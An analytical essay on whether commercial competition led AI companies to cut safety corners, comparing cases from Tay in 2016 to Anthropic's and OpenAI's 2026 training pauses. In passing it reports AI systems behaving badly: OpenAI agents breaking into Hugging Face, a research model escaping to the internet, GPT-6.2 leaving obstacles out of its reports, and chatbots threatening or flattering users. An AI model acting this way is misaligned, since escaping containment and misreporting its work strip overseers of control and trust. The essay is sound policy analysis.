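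Google also learned from Microsoft's trouble. It capped the number of exchanges in a Bard conversation from the first day, whereas Microsoft had added a cap only ten days after its launch, once the chatbot's threats were in the news. Bard got many facts wrong, but it did not make a similar series of threats. The race model leaves out this kind of learning, in which the company that moves second can study the first one's accident. Competition seems to have made Google release a chatbot it would otherwise have held back, but Microsoft's experience with Sydney made that chatbot somewhat safer.

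### Tay, Galactica and an unreleased Claude

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it 16 hours later, after it posted more than 96,000 messages, some of them racist. Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the kind that users tried. Its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice had held about 40 million conversations without a major incident, which probably gave the company false confidence. Technology companies were interested in chatbots that spring, but there is no evidence that a rival's plans determined Tay's launch date.

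Microsoft missed an obvious fault in Tay even though it wasn't racing a competitor. Commercial stakes may explain why it withdrew Tay but kept Bing Chat. Tay earned nothing and threatened nobody's business, so Microsoft suffered only embarrassment by withdrawing it, whereas withdrawing Bing Chat would have meant giving up its best opportunity in search. That favours the pessimists. But Tay also posted its abuse publicly, while Bing Chat insulted users in individual conversations, and Microsoft could limit those conversations more easily than it could stop strangers from teaching Tay slurs.

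Meta released a demonstration of Galactica, its model trained on scientific papers, on 15 November 2022. Meta had warned users that the model could produce false statements, and scientists soon showed that it did so fluently. Meta took the demonstration down within three days. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented facts and references, and left it online. ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing products in history, while Meta got no visible reward for withdrawing Galactica promptly. When deciding what to do about Sydney, Microsoft executives could have concluded from this that keeping a flawed chatbot online was better for business than withdrawing it.

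Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had meanwhile finished a version of Claude in the summer of 2022. It kept the model for safety research and internal testing, partly because it feared that a release would start a race. This caution came before any public failure and was probably a large sacrifice, since Claude might have reached the public before ChatGPT. But the delay did not prevent the race, which OpenAI started a few months later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, once other chatbots were on the market and its rivals had made restraint pointless, much as the race model would predict.

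### Two failures in 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas, and within days OpenAI replaced it with the previous one. According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's automatic tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. OpenAI released it, and later wrote that this had been the wrong decision. It had no test for flattery, and it had given users' thumbs-up ratings more influence over the training, which may have rewarded the model for pleasing people.

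In this case OpenAI overrode a warning, but the known reason was a favourable trial, not a competitor's launch date. OpenAI was always competing for users, though, and a measure of what users like is partly a measure of commercial success. The reversal was also easier than Microsoft's would have been, because OpenAI could restore an older GPT-4o that people already used, while Microsoft had no earlier Bing Chat worth going back to.

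xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had more warning. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok had inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations on X, Musk's social network, and xAI had promised closer monitoring. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, restricted the chatbot and apologised. It blamed instructions that had told Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, and said they had been active for 16 hours.

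The company nevertheless presented its next model, Grok 4, on the evening of 9 July. Within a week the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for three of its competitors. Competition shaped Grok, since Musk had marketed it as blunter than rival chatbots. The fault was therefore a by-product of what xAI was trying to sell, and a later launch date would not have removed it. But xAI launched a new model only one day after the failure, which suggests that the failure had little influence on its schedule.

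### Murati's testimony

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave testimony in *Musk v. Altman* that readers could easily mistake for evidence about Bing Chat. The court saw her video deposition on 6 May 2026. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Murati testified that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

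According to The Verge's account, carried by Techyes (2026), she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. The claim-checking site Lenz quotes her conclusion that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing".

The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, and *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* repeats that identification. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, nine months after Microsoft launched Bing Chat. Murati's testimony is therefore not about the February launch or the disputed Indian test.

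Murati's testimony does suggest that, in the same year, the head of OpenAI was willing to let a new model avoid review, which is close to Rosie Campbell's worry about habits. But her account of what Altman told her does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo reached the public without a review, and nothing in the published testimony attributes his statement to pressure from a rival. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers cited Murati when they attacked Altman's credibility. She called her criticism "completely management related".

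### A broken pledge and a withheld model

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. It removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This is the clearest case of competition limiting caution, because a company known for its attention to safety wrote into its policy that its willingness to stop depended on its rivals. No product had failed, so nobody has to guess whether haste or ignorance caused a fault. One can defend the change because a company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful one, but anyone who makes that argument accepts the pessimists' view that competition discourages caution.

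Anthropic weakened its promise to be careful that month, but it acted more cautiously than its policy required. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that he said this months after the fact.

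### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses followed failures. In July 2026 its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, Heath reported in TIME (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026).

In September another research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October.

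OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could have believed the pause was still in force. In a separate pilot review, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

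OpenAI handled GPT-6.1 Astra differently, acting before the public had used the model. On 28 September it said it was holding the model back over concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about what it might do without permission. If Microsoft had applied the same rule to Bing Chat, it would have held the launch as soon as one of its testers got a threat.

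The summer's incidents had already put OpenAI under scrutiny, and it announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so its caution was partly a response to outside pressure. Still, it gave up a planned release during what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) called a "heated battle" with Anthropic for business customers.

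The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks later and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Nobody has shown that OpenAI chose the date because of the listing. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model with tighter limits on help with hacking and admitted that these made it less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. A company that cared only about winning customers would not have accepted those limits.

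Other results are less reassuring. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work to users. According to OpenAI's safety document, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles when reporting what it had done. GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1, since the comparison is with the earlier public model. But OpenAI released a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one of the areas that had led it to hold back GPT-6.1.

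### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026).

Their employers soon went further. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed the idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists domestic and foreign competition, the profit motive and Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a slowdown. It also notes that the leading companies could, in theory, slow down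 whenever they liked.

On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article. The executives then repeated their appeals. On 30 November Amodei proposed legal powers to block dangerous models, while Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass people. That week Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said there was "no path forward without regulation", less than four years after Nadella had hoped to start a race.

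The people who made these statements know the pressure first-hand, and they agree with the pessimists about it. But blaming the race also gives executives an excuse for staying in it, and strict rules might burden smaller rivals more than their own companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it should restrain. Executives with these motives could still be describing the pressure accurately, but how their companies act is better evidence of it than what they call for.

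Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed the first and longest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced the passage, in which Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. He thought six weeks was a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies seldom have more than a few months' lead over one another. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explained that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any model that advanced the frontier to help make its successors more capable.

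The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when the work resumes. But Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could bring legal trouble, so the blog accepts that the company postponed something. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing new products, including two models on 9 November. Smaller-scale research continued too, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), though Anthropic was moving well over 100 employees from other work to safety, security and related teams.

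The delay was also short compared with how much Anthropic had sped up. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46, it would still do 92 weeks' worth of work in a year at its earlier pace. Investors didn't punish the company either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

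Anthropic had also committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI had matched that commitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised both companies for giving evaluators access but judged that neither had fully kept the promise, partly because they had trade secrets to protect. Competition seems to have weakened a safety measure that both companies had publicly chosen.

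### Sorting the cases

The table puts the cases side by side. "Pressure" covers only what somebody has documented, since every company has competitors.

| Case | Competitive pressure | Prior warning | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | None documented | Known risk of abuse | Withdrew it in 16 hours | Microsoft never brought it back |
| Claude, 2022 | Chance to be first | Company's own fear of a race | Held it back for months | ChatGPT came first |
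| Galactica, 2022 | None documented | Company's own disclaimers | Withdrew it within three days | ChatGPT succeeded despite similar errors |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Strong | Complaints from India; reported OpenAI advice | Restricted it, kept it running | Few lasting costs |
| Bard, 2023 | Strong | Reviewers opposed release | Released it with limits | Wrong answers, no run of threats |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | General | Some testers uneasy | Withdrew it within days | Previous version returned |
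| Grok, July 2025 | General | Similar failure in May | Deleted posts, changed instructions | New model a day later |
| Anthropic's pledge, 2026 | Stated in the policy | Not applicable | Removed the promise | Later delayed training anyway |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | Strong | Its agents' intrusions | Stopped some training | Resumed after repairs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Strong | Its own tests | Shelved it | Successor in seven weeks |
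| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | Strong | No incident | Postponed training | Unknown by early December |

Bard and the removed pledge support the claim that competition overrides caution. The unreleased Claude, the withheld Mythos, Anthropic's training delay and, with reservations, GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence against it, because in each case a company gave up a commercial advantage before the public had used the model. In the cases of Tay, Galactica, the GPT-4o update, Grok and OpenAI's training pauses, companies became careful after something had gone wrong, and most of these cases provide little evidence about whether competition caused the original mistake.

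Three of the four contrary cases come from Anthropic. Its staff and customers choose it partly for its reputation, and Amodei has said he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Caution can therefore help a company compete, at least while few competitors are cautious. The delays that count against the claim also all lasted weeks or months, and none of these companies permanently gave up a kind of model because it was dangerous.

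### The launches nobody remembers

The table includes only cases that somebody noticed, and people notice failures more easily than delays. A chatbot that threatens a journalist makes the front page, but when an engineer asks for another month of testing and gets it, there is usually no public record. Meena's cancellation became widely known only when reporters investigated Google three years later, and Mythos had been withheld from customers for months before Amodei explained what he thought the company had lost by waiting.

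An invented example shows how much this could distort the picture. Suppose companies face 100 choices between an earlier launch and a safer one. They choose safety 80 times and speed 20 times, and half of the hurried launches fail in public. The public hears about all ten failures but only one in 20 of the delays, or four. Someone who counted the known cases would find that companies chose speed in ten of 14, or 71%, when the true figure was 20%.

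The same example contains ten hurried launches that turned out well. Nobody would count those as reckless either, so some of the evidence for the pessimists' view goes unnoticed because the companies were lucky. Companies can also conceal failures inside their laboratories, and they have begun to publicize their delays, as Anthropic did. By 2026, a training delay could make the front page and raise a company's share price. We can no longer safely assume that the known cases make companies look worse than they are, though that is still the better guess for 2023.

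### How far one episode should move a belief

The distortion matters even to a reader who takes only one case, Bing Chat, and asks what follows from it. Compare two explanations. Under the first, competition regularly overrides caution. Under the second, companies often miss faults in a new technology whether or not a rival is pressing them. The second also predicts an occasional Sydney. The standard way to weigh them is to multiply the odds on the first explanation by the ratio of the two probabilities that each gives to the evidence:

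new odds = old odds × P(evidence | competition) ÷ P(evidence | carelessness)

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. A reader initially gives the competition explanation a 40% chance of being right. Any given launch has an 8% chance of a notorious failure if that explanation is right and a 5% chance if the cause is ordinary carelessness. A failure is therefore 1.6 times as likely under the competition explanation, so seeing one raises the odds of that explanation from 2:3 to 3.2:3, or from 40% to about 52%. If carelessness produced such failures in only 1% of launches, the ratio would be 8 and the probability would rise to 84%.

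Even 52% is too high for most readers. It applies to someone who picked out Bing Chat before knowing how the launch would go, but most readers heard of it because it failed. If there were 50 launches and they would have heard about whichever one failed, their evidence is only that at least one of the 50 did. The chance of that is 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or 98%, if competition is to blame and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, if carelessness is. The ratio falls to 1.07, and the reader's 40% becomes 42%.

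Counting all the failures would distinguish the explanations better, since the first predicts four in 50 launches and the second two or three, but the difference is small and nobody has a full list of launches. The details of a case can distinguish them more clearly. A company that had missed a fault would not have had reviewers asking it to stop, and would have had no reason to remove their recommendation. Although Bard never threatened anybody, its launch should be stronger evidence for the pessimists' view than Bing Chat's if The New York Times' sources were right about that document.
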